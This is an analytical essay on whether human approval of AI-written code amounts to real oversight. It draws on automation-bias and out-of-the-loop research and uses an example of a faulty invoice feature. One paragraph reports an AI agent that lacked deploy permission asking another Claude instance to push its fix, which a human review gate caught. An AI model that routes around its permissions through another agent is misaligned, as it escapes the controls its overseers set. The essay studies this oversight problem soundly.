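# Automation bias and out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity as explanations for nominal human approval of AI-written code

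## What does it mean for a person to approve AI-written code?

A person approves AI-written code by recording a decision to let an AI system's change into a software project. Long before AI could program, software teams had a colleague read and approve a programmer's change before it went in. AI coding agents, which take an instruction in ordinary language and then write, run and correct code on their own, now write most of the code at several large technology companies. The companies report that people still approve that code.

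Approvals are easy to count, but readers of the count usually want to know whether the approvers would have stopped a bad change, which is much harder to find out.

### One change, from instruction to merge

Suppose an online bookshop wants to let customers download old invoices. Ruth, one of its programmers, asks a coding agent to add this feature. The agent searches the shop's code to find where the invoices are, then writes about 240 lines across nine files, including some new tests. It works on a separate copy of the code, so customers notice nothing yet. Half an hour later it opens a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for review before they join the main version. The page shows every added and deleted line under a description that the agent also wrote.

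The new code has a serious fault. It checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the invoice they request belongs to them, so anyone with an account can try other invoice numbers and read strangers' names, addresses and purchases. This is a familiar kind of mistake. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, deputy head of information security at the AI company Anthropic, gives "user A can never read user B's data" as an example of a rule the company tests for.

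Opening the pull request triggers a server to build the shop's software with the change and run several thousand small automated tests, including the ones the agent has just written. The agent's tests confirm that a logged-in customer gets an invoice and that a logged-out visitor does not. In both the code and the tests, the agent missed the case where one logged-in customer requests another's invoice, so every test passes.

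Another AI system then reviews the change. It points out a duplicated function, the agent removes the duplicate, and the AI reviewer raises no issues on a second pass. Owen, a colleague of Ruth's, opens the pull request and finds a row of green ticks, a clear description and no unresolved comments. He scrolls through the nine files and clicks approve. Ruth merges the change into the main version, and it reaches customers that evening.

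Everything Owen needed was on his screen. The line that fetches the invoice mentions an invoice number and no customer.

### The directing developer and the independent reviewer

Ruth is the directing developer, who gave the AI its task and accepted the result. Owen is the independent reviewer, whose job is to judge work he did not direct. If the bookshop announces that people approve all its AI-written code, Owen's click makes the announcement true. But it would also be true if the shop had no Owen and Ruth merged the agent's work herself after glancing over it.

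Ruth and Owen are both badly placed to judge the change, for different reasons. Ruth knows what she asked for and may have watched the agent do it, but she wants the feature finished. Owen has less at stake but also knows less about the change. His limited knowledge mattered less when a human author had chosen every line and could answer for it, and his approval recorded a second human reading. With an AI-written change, his may be the only close reading, or nobody may have read the code closely at all.

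Many companies require approval. Code-hosting platforms such as GitHub let an administrator lock the main version of a project so that nobody can merge a pull request until a set number of people other than its author have approved it. The requirement is meant partly to maintain quality and partly to enforce separation of duties, an old accounting principle under which no one person can both make a change and approve it. An auditor can later check a sample of merged changes to confirm that someone other than the author approved each one.

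That check establishes little more than that the step took place. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, but that certification has a similar limit. Certifiers examine whether management processes exist, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the standard does not address what the staff understand.

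Coding agents also make the phrase "other than its author" ambiguous. If the agent opens the pull request under its own account, a rule that only stops authors from approving their own work does not stop Ruth, and her approval can count in place of Owen's. A company can write the rule to exclude her, but an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell whether it did.

Still, a required approval can be an effective check. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that diagnosed faults in live systems but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, the agent sent an unprompted message to another instance of Claude (Anthropic's AI model) that could write code, asking it to push the fix. A human review gate caught this. One case doesn't establish what share of faulty changes reviewers stop, but it does show that someone was paying attention at this gate.

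### What the companies report

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2024), told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, "then reviewed and accepted by engineers". The share reached 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). In 2026 Google said that engineers had "approved" this code. The omission of "reviewed" may not be significant, since the wording comes from an executive's speeches and posts. Neither version specifies whether the engineer was the developer directing the AI or somebody else, or how much of the code the engineer read.

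The work involved in approving code had also changed. Pichai called the new way of working "truly agentic", and Semafor reported that engineers who had once prompted an AI to complete their code now supervised teams of agents. Someone who accepts nine finished files may not have seen each line in context, as they would have when accepting suggested lines while typing. By October 2026, Pichai considered the percentage of AI-written code no longer relevant at Google, which now tracked productivity and quality instead, according to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*.

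The figure for Anthropic is slightly higher. *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged there in May 2026 at more than 80%, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But if people are to read the code before it is merged, they have eight times as much to read.

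Clinton gives the same 80% and describes the engineers as "directing, setting intent, and owning final approval". But Clinton also explains that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and that Claude reviews and merges some of the rest, with people checking a sample afterwards. "Owning final approval" must therefore mean something closer to being responsible for what gets merged than to judging every pull request. An approval in a company's log can also be automatic. Clinton cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests this way. In what follows, "approval" means a human decision.

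People rely on these approvals for more than code quality. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of AI researchers, issued a consensus statement that no AI system should replicate or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". At a company whose AI writes the code for the next AI, pull requests are one place where humans would have to give that approval. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written output without comprehending it is "meaningless". They also note that Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 as work that AI "leads". In that category the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", but the definition does not require the human to understand them.

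"Meaningless" slightly overstates it. Owen could have a good reason to refuse a change he does not understand, such as that it alters the payment system when Ruth asked only for invoices. But approving a change without understanding it does not justify the reliance that the 2024 statement places on approval.

### Silent, substantive and nominal approval

A silent approval is one with no written comment. Researchers can identify a substantive review in the records as a human review with at least one written comment. Comments from AI reviewers don't count, because a long comment thread may contain no human thought. Clinton reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but links the rise to AI reviewers, which now have to write a proof that each finding is valid.

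A nominal approval is one that the reviewer would have given whether or not the change had a serious fault. No record can show this directly, because it is a claim about what would have happened. Owen might carefully read all 240 lines of a sound change, find nothing to say, and approve it without comment. Or he might ask Ruth to rename a button, then approve the change without looking at how it works. Comments are only a rough measure of scrutiny, because the first review would be recorded as silent and the second as substantive.

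Even the leaked invoices do not prove that Owen's approval was nominal, because careful reviewers also miss faults. Perhaps he would have stopped a more obvious fault, such as a password in plain view, and this one was too subtle for him to notice. We would need to know how he responds to a range of faulty changes to find out.

The number of approvals is little help in judging whether a reviewer catches faults. Suppose the bookshop's agents propose 1,000 changes in a year and 20 of them contain a serious fault. A reviewer who approves everything unread records 1,000 approvals, 980 of them correct. A reviewer who catches half of the faults and rejects no sound changes records 990. The two tallies differ by only 1%, although the detection rates are zero and 50%. As the AI improves, the tallies get closer and more of the unread approvals are correct.

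### Four conditions for effective oversight

If the count doesn't settle whether Owen's approval is oversight, we can ask what oversight requires of him. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

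Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Owen has it if the merge waits for his approval, but not if the code is already running by the time he sees it or if a manager overrides every refusal within the hour. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to change something "pseudo-options", and give the example of a stop button that does not work.

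Epistemic access means "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", not perfect knowledge. Owen doesn't have to know how the shop turns an invoice into a file, but he does have to know that invoices are private to each customer, that this code fetches them by number alone, and that refusing the change will keep the fault out. His review failed because he lacked this knowledge, even though the relevant line was on his screen.

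Owen has self-control, in the paper's sense, if he can choose any course of action open to him and carry it out. That includes keeping his attention on the work. The paper's example is a person who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A reviewer on the fortieth clean pull request of the day is in a similar position, and wanting to do the job well may not be enough to keep him reading.

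The last condition, fitting intentions, requires that Owen want to reduce the risk while giving other interests due weight. He might instead want to clear his review queue before the weekend. Ruth's case is more difficult because her role itself creates a conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who uses an AI system to hire the best candidates and must also guard against its unfairness, where success at one task can undermine the other. A directing developer who approves her own agent's work has a similar conflict. Companies may be able to reduce the problem partly by changing how they arrange the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, suggests that more motivating work could make the right intentions more likely, though designers cannot rule out ill will.

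The approval record can show that the merge waited for Owen, which is some evidence of causal power. It does not show whether he met the other conditions, because it does not record what he knew, whether he was paying attention or what he wanted.

On the definition that Sterz and colleagues adopt, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. If Owen had no real chance of knowing about the fault, he was not morally responsible for letting it through, even if the log has his name beside the change. A company that promises human accountability can assign it by policy, but it has to create the conditions for moral responsibility.

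One weakness is that the paper deliberately leaves open how much of each condition is enough. A reviewer needs less knowledge to approve a change to a colour scheme than a change to customer records, but the paper does not specify how much less. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a more measurable standard, by which oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer and less severe. For code review, this suggests measuring the detection rate. The four conditions remain useful for working out why a detection rate is low.

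Owen could have refused the change, and we may suppose he meant to do his job. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers two explanations for what went wrong. Automation bias would mean that he relied on automated output (the agent's finished code, the green ticks and the clean AI review) instead of checking the change himself. Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity would mean that, after AI took over the writing, he no longer knew the shop's code well enough to notice, understand and correct the fault. Both are meant to explain why a competent person who is free to refuse a change would approve it whether or not it is seriously faulty.

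## What did the experiments on automation bias find?

If Owen missed the invoice fault because no tool flagged it, he made what human-factors researchers call an omission error. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that other available evidence shows to be wrong. Owen would have made one if the AI reviewer had declared the access rules correct and recommended merging, and he had followed that advice with the contradicting line of code on his screen. Automation bias covers both kinds of error.

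Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulator experiments. Airliners had computers that monitored the instruments and advised the crew long before software teams had similar tools.

### Students with and without an automated aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who did the same work without one. The details are in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research.

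Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short trials on a desktop computer. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a drifting circle. They also had to press one button whenever a map showed the aircraft passing a waypoint, and another whenever the needle on any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid on the screen that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

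Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. The unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Both groups had the same joystick task and gauges, so the aid must have caused the difference.

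When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time (an average of 3.92 out of six). Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. The 65% rate has no comparison group, because students without an aid have no instruction to follow.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so too much faith in its reliability does not seem to explain their errors. Both omission and commission errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints (correlations of 0.44 and 0.66, respectively). Students who thought the aid often gave bad instructions made fewer errors. Skitka reports the reverse, that students who rated the aid most reliable erred least, and finds this puzzling, but the labels in the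 table suggest the less puzzling reading given here. The students answered these questions after the session, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

The aid also helped. Over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 and the unaided students to about 84. The aided students got about eleven more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the twelve that it got wrong. If those rates held, the aid would raise the total as long as it was wrong on fewer than about one event in five. But the total gives every event the same weight, and an aid that helps a reviewer catch ten misnamed buttons but miss one leak of the shop's customer addresses does more harm than good. The total has the same weakness as a count of approvals, since the aided students scored better overall but missed over thirteen times as many of the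 unannounced events.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), found that professionals also missed automation failures. They tested 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits, unlike the students, who had only ten minutes' practice. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers planted a few specific failures, such as an altitude that the flight computer loaded wrongly without any alert, instead of setting a percentage for the automation's reliability as they had with the students. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures, although they could have noticed each one from their displays.

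In another planted failure, which could lead pilots to make a commission error, the engine alert system reported a fire that did not exist. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

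Some pilots also remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. They knew the right procedure and believed they had followed it. Engineers asked how they review code could be mistaken in the same way.

One false alarm with no comparison group cannot show how much the automation contributed to the pilots' decisions. A fire warning calls for a quick response, and ignoring a real fire could be worse than shutting down an engine unnecessarily, although the pilots' own answers count against this defence. Aviation Today reports a separate experiment with a comparison, in which 25% of the pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews whose equipment sensed the engine's state for them.

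### Automation that fails at a steady rate

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed in 1993 that people's monitoring of an automated system depends on how the system behaves over time. Their participants, who were not pilots, used a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the system missed.

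The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the automation's failures, while those with variable reliability caught about 82%. The difference appeared after about twenty minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the engine display, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied.

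The researchers took this as evidence of complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its known reliability warrants. Complacency seems to arise only when the system behaves predictably and the person using it has other work to do. A programmer meets both conditions if their coding agent performs consistently and they have a review queue and a feature of their own to finish.

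### Two people watching one screen

A rule that a second person must approve each change is based on the idea that two people catch more errors than one. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), from the same group of researchers, comes closest of these experiments to testing that idea. It used the student simulator again, with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and map while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

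Pairs and people working alone did not differ significantly. Across all the conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had missed 31% of events independently of the other, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time.

So the lapses were probably not independent. Both students relied on the same aid, and when it was silent, both had the same reason to look elsewhere. People also often put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Aviation Today reports Skitka's suggestion that people may treat the computer itself as a teammate. The experiment cannot separate these causes. A companion study at NASA also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

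Ruth and Owen differ from a crew because Owen reads the change after it is finished, can take as long as he likes and doesn't have to operate a joystick at the same time. But he sees the same green ticks and clean AI review that Ruth saw, and in that respect his reading is less independent of hers than it is supposed to be under the approval rule.

The experimenters also told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and others that they must. Half saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither the order to check nor the prompt made a significant difference. Explaining omission and commission errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors but made no difference to omission errors. Participants who received the explanation followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check.

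This makes sense because a wrong instruction arrives at a particular moment and concerns a particular gauge, so a forewarned person knows when and where to look. An omission error comes without any cue. A company could train its reviewers to distrust an AI reviewer's comments, and they could still miss what it had failed to mention, which was Owen's problem.

### Does accountability make people check?

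Clinton says Anthropic's engineers are responsible for final approval of the code. If people check more carefully when they have to answer for a decision, this responsibility could reduce automation bias by itself.

There is some evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested social accountability as a remedy with two groups of participants and reported on those who perceived themselves as accountable. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students in the simulator and found that those who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors. *Check the box!*, a later paper on AI in hiring, draws the same conclusion from that experiment.

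Mosier and colleagues tried this remedy with professional pilots, telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance, but it had no significant effect. Pilots in either group who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern afterwards, by sorting the pilots according to their answers. Feeling accountable may have made them check, or conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. The experimenter's instruction may also have added little because airline pilots already answer for their decisions at work.

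The result with students also raises a practical problem, because it depended on what the students were accountable for. An engineer whose manager praises quick merges is accountable for speed, regardless of the policy on ownership.

### From attention to error, step by step

Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor machines and automation bias in people who take advice from machines. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the two together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and traced both to how people allocate attention.

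Their model begins with a person's readiness to rely on automation, which they call complacency potential. It depends partly on the person's character and attitude to technology, and partly on how reliable and consistent the system is, with more reliable and consistent systems encouraging it.

Whether this readiness affects behaviour depends on the situation, and workload matters most. Someone with several tasks has to divide their attention, and is likely to give less of it to the task the machine already handles. They then look less often at the raw information that would expose a fault, or look without taking it in. They may lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what will come next.

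Most lapses in checking do no harm, because the automation is usually right. A lapse leads to an omission or commission error only if the automation fails during it. Each uneventful success makes the person more willing to rely on the system, because it suggests that checking was unnecessary. Psychologists call this process learned carelessness. Noticing a failure makes the person less willing to rely on the system, and this effect is probably stronger.

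An unnoticed failure presumably feels like a success. Owen approved the invoice change, the shop kept running that evening, and he concluded that a quick scroll was enough. The leak may not be discovered for months, and by then he will have approved hundreds more changes. The corrective half of the loop therefore works slowly in code review, if at all.

Under the model, a person could make a commission error either by never looking at the contradicting evidence or by looking and giving it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these by giving people the evidence so that they didn't have to look for it. Seventy students read about an aircraft in trouble, where the computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. They then chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the reliability of each source and the distance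 to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't check other sources, and that they have no general preference for a computer's recommendations. The scenario differs greatly from a cockpit, since the students had both reports set out for them and nothing else to do. Still, it suggests an easy remedy, putting the contradicting evidence next to the recommendation. Owen's case shows the limit of this remedy, because the line that fetches the invoice was already on his screen, but he would have had to work out for himself that it was evidence against the green ticks.

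Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Instructions can still reduce it, however. In the crew experiment, explaining the two kinds of error cut commission errors by about a third, which would be a worthwhile improvement in most workplaces.

### How large is the effect in medicine?

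Doctors have worked with computer advice for decades, and their decisions are easier to check against correct answers than programmers' decisions are. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the research on automation bias in 2012. They screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, from medicine and other fields. In the studies of clinical advice whose results they could pool, incorrect advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). If people got 40 of 100 hard cases wrong without advice, they would get about 50 wrong with incorrect advice.

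Other studies measure how often people abandon a correct answer. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites one in which clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI system's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment with a much larger effect.

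Most of these effects are far smaller than the simulator's 65%. The measures differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the set-up probably matters too. The radiography participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and the image was their only task. The students in the simulator saw the instruction first and were also handling a joystick. A code reviewer like Owen is somewhere in between. He has time to read, but he sees the agent's description and the test results before he has formed his own view.

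### Is complacency more than a word for missing things?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) argued that the experiments on complacency had not shown any complacency. They reasoned that a person monitoring several instruments cannot watch them all at once, and should look less often at the ones that seldom need it. Even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will therefore miss things. Complacency means checking too little, so we cannot conclude from a missed signal that someone was complacent unless we know how much checking would have been right.

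In Skitka's simulator, a needle that entered the red zone returned to a safe value after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button. A student who glanced at the gauges every twenty seconds would therefore miss about half of the unannounced events. That may still be often enough, because the aid would announce nearly all events and every glance took attention away from the joystick. The unaided group shows that people can catch 97% of these events, but not that a person with a good aid should watch the gauges that closely.

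In its simplest form the missing standard is a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a serious fault, *d* the chance that a careful reading would find it, *L* the loss if the fault gets through, and *c* the cost of the reading. The reading is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In the bookshop, 20 changes in 1,000 had a serious fault. If a careful reader catches half of them, *p* × *d* is 0.01, and reading a change carefully is worthwhile when a fault would do harm equivalent to more than 100 times the work of reading. If the reading takes an hour, the threshold is 100 hours of work, and a leak of customers' names and addresses would surely exceed it. Careful reading may well not be worthwhile for a change to the colour of a button. If the agent improves until only 2 changes in 1,000 have a serious fault, the threshold rises to 1,000 hours. A reviewer who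 reads less as the agent improves could therefore be making a sensible decision, but an observer who saw only the missed faults could not distinguish this from complacency.

Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". The fault may lie with whoever designed a job in which the operator could not look often enough.

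In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the related criticism that complacency is one of several terms in human factors that rename an outcome but are treated as explanations of it. For example, an investigator might attribute a pilot's missed warning to complacency when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. No evidence could count against such an explanation. Saying that Owen approved faulty code because of automation bias would be just as circular if his approval were the only sign of the bias.

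The choice of word also affects how organisations respond to these errors. Alberdi et al. (2009), writing about computer support in health care, argue that terms such as "over-reliance" suggest a misunderstanding of what causes them. An organisation that believes its staff rely too much on a tool will tend to retrain them or rewrite the procedures, and neither helps when the errors have another cause. The crew experiment supports part of this argument, since none of the instructions given to crews reduced omission errors.

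In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to such critics by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. They argued that researchers can measure these states separately from performance, through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings. The concepts also yield predictions that could turn out false. For example, if constant reliability lowers detection by drawing attention to other tasks, the effect should disappear when there are no other tasks, and in the 1993 experiments it did.

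This answers Dekker and Hollnagel well, but it answers Moray and Inagaki less well, because predicting when people will check less doesn't establish how much they should check. That requires calculating the optimum. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, by assigning a cost to each way of dividing attention. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more "expensive" way than others, which is evidence of complacency that doesn't depend on counting missed signals. But the best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas reliability matters a great deal in the bookshop calculation. The verdict depends on which costs the modeller includes, so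 the modeller has to state and defend them.

### What a study has to measure

To meet two of these objections, a study has to record what people checked, separately from whether they caught the fault, and compare those checks with a standard fixed in advance. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with a simulated life-support system and an automated aid that diagnosed its faults. For each diagnosis, they listed the readings needed to confirm it, then counted how many of those each participant opened. They defined complacency as opening fewer readings than needed, and could measure it even on trials where the aid was right and nobody made an error.

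The list of readings sets a standard of complete checking, but Moray and Inagaki could still reply that complete checking isn't always worth the effort. The researcher therefore needs to know how often the automation is wrong, how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error does. To show that the automation caused people to check less than they should, the study also needs a comparison group that does the same task without it, as in Skitka's experiment with the students.

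A researcher could test for automation bias in the invoice change by deciding beforehand which lines a reviewer must read to confirm that invoices stay private, then tracking where each reviewer looked and for how long. Some reviewers would see the change with its clean AI review and others without it. Automation bias would be a good explanation if those who saw the clean review spent less time on those lines, less than the stakes called for, and let the fault through more often. If both groups read the lines equally closely and still missed the fault, the cause would be something else, perhaps how well they knew the shop's code.

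## What is out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, and how does it arise?

Even if Owen had read the invoice code slowly, with no AI review to reassure him, he could still have missed the fault. To see that fetching an invoice by its number alone is dangerous, he needed to know how the rest of the shop's code keeps customers' records apart. Programmers used to pick up that kind of knowledge by writing the code.

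Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity can arise when automation takes over a task that a person would otherwise control by hand. The "loop" is the cycle in which the person looks at the state of the thing they are controlling, decides what to do, acts, and sees what changed. A person who only watches a machine go through that cycle learns less from it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea comes mostly from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that is mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators the remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

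Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

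To take over a plant, an operator needs a sense of what it is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information. He may also be out of practice, so that he turns a control too far, waits to see the result, and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own correction. The plant is also malfunctioning when he takes over, so running it requires more skill than usual.

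Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that was gradually losing an engine. The autopilot corrected for the loss, so the pilot did not know about it until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

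Bainbridge also described a problem that practice would not solve. Companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, taking more factors into account in less time, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow the computer's reasoning as it happens, so they can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. It is not obvious that someone whose judgement was too poor to make the decision can judge this well enough.

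Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and on knowledge of particular plants, not on a new experiment. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Researchers spent the next decades testing the paper's claims about how people lose touch with an automated process.

### Noticing, understanding and skill

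The name "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" comes from Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist who had since the late 1970s been comparing people who control a system with people who monitor it. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, he defines it as the loss of the first two levels of situation awareness proposed by the engineer Mica Endsley. Her levels are perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. People who lose the first two miss failures, and when they do notice one, they don't understand what the automation was doing, so they step in wrongly, too late or not at all.

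Kaber and Endsley also list the decay of manual skill as a consequence of being out of the loop. This is the third loss, and the three develop at different speeds.

A person monitoring an automated system gets slower at detecting failures within a single session, because their attention drifts during an uneventful half hour or goes to another task. A person controlling the system by hand keeps looking at the readings they need for the next action, so they are more likely to notice something odd, although Bainbridge adds that manual operators may be just as poor at noticing changes in readings they don't use.

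A person can lack an understanding of the current state from the start of a session, because that understanding comes from doing the work. Bainbridge describes a controller's mental picture of the process as a set of predictions and decisions rather than a list of readings. Someone who has not made any predictions or decisions does not have this picture. The plant operators Bainbridge describes needed 15 to 30 minutes to build it, and a failure may require a response sooner.

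Skill takes months or years to fade. People retrieve knowledge easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge gives the contrasting example of a school subject that readers passed an exam in and have not thought about since. Skill can also be lost over a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, and the automation is "riding on their skills". Their successors may never acquire those skills, because they understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practice.

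### An expert system that stopped working

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether automation by itself reduces people's understanding. Their participants made decisions in a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions.

The experimenters varied how much participants decided for themselves. At one extreme, participants decided without help, and at the other, the system decided and acted alone. In between, the system recommended an option and left the choice to the participant, acted only if the participant consented, or acted unless the participant vetoed it. The consent condition is close to Owen's position, since the agent has done the work and needs his agreement to proceed.

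Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had been working with full automation took longer to decide than those who had been deciding by hand. The effect was smaller at intermediate levels of control. The full-automation group also had lower situation awareness, but only at the level of understanding. They perceived the basic facts about as well as the others did, but were worse at saying what those facts meant for their goals.

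This pattern helps distinguish between three possible causes of lost awareness: inattention or complacency, changes in the feedback people get from automation, and a shift from actively working things out to passively watching the automation do it. If the participants had stopped watching, they should have lost track of the facts as well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

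Their conclusion fits what psychologists know about memory. Bainbridge had cited research showing that people remember information better the more they think about its meaning, and wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it. A well-written summary of a code change might have the same drawback.

"Most likely" is the right strength for the claim because Endsley and Kiris inferred the cause partly by ruling out others. A short laboratory task is also poorly suited to detecting inattention, which takes time to develop. Both causes could operate together in a long shift.

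### Does it help to keep some of the work?

If passivity causes the problem, giving people part of the task should help. Endsley and David Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. Assigning each function to the person, the computer or both gave them ten levels of automation, from level one, where the person does everything, to level ten, where the computer does. Ruth's arrangement with her coding agent resembles level nine, which they call supervisory control. At that level, the computer generates, selects and carries out the options, and the person shares only the monitoring.

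Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times without warning, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and measured situation awareness by asking the student what was happening.

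While the automation worked, students gained most from having the computer carry out their decisions. But when it failed, students who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered worse.

Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer selected the option, though the earlier navigation experiment might suggest the opposite. Perhaps students with one less decision to make had more attention left for the screen. Nothing else in the experiment competed for that attention, whereas a programmer whose agent is working usually has something else to do.

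These experiments therefore don't support a general rule that a medium amount of automation is best. Which part of the work a person keeps seems to matter more than how much they keep.

### The higher the tree

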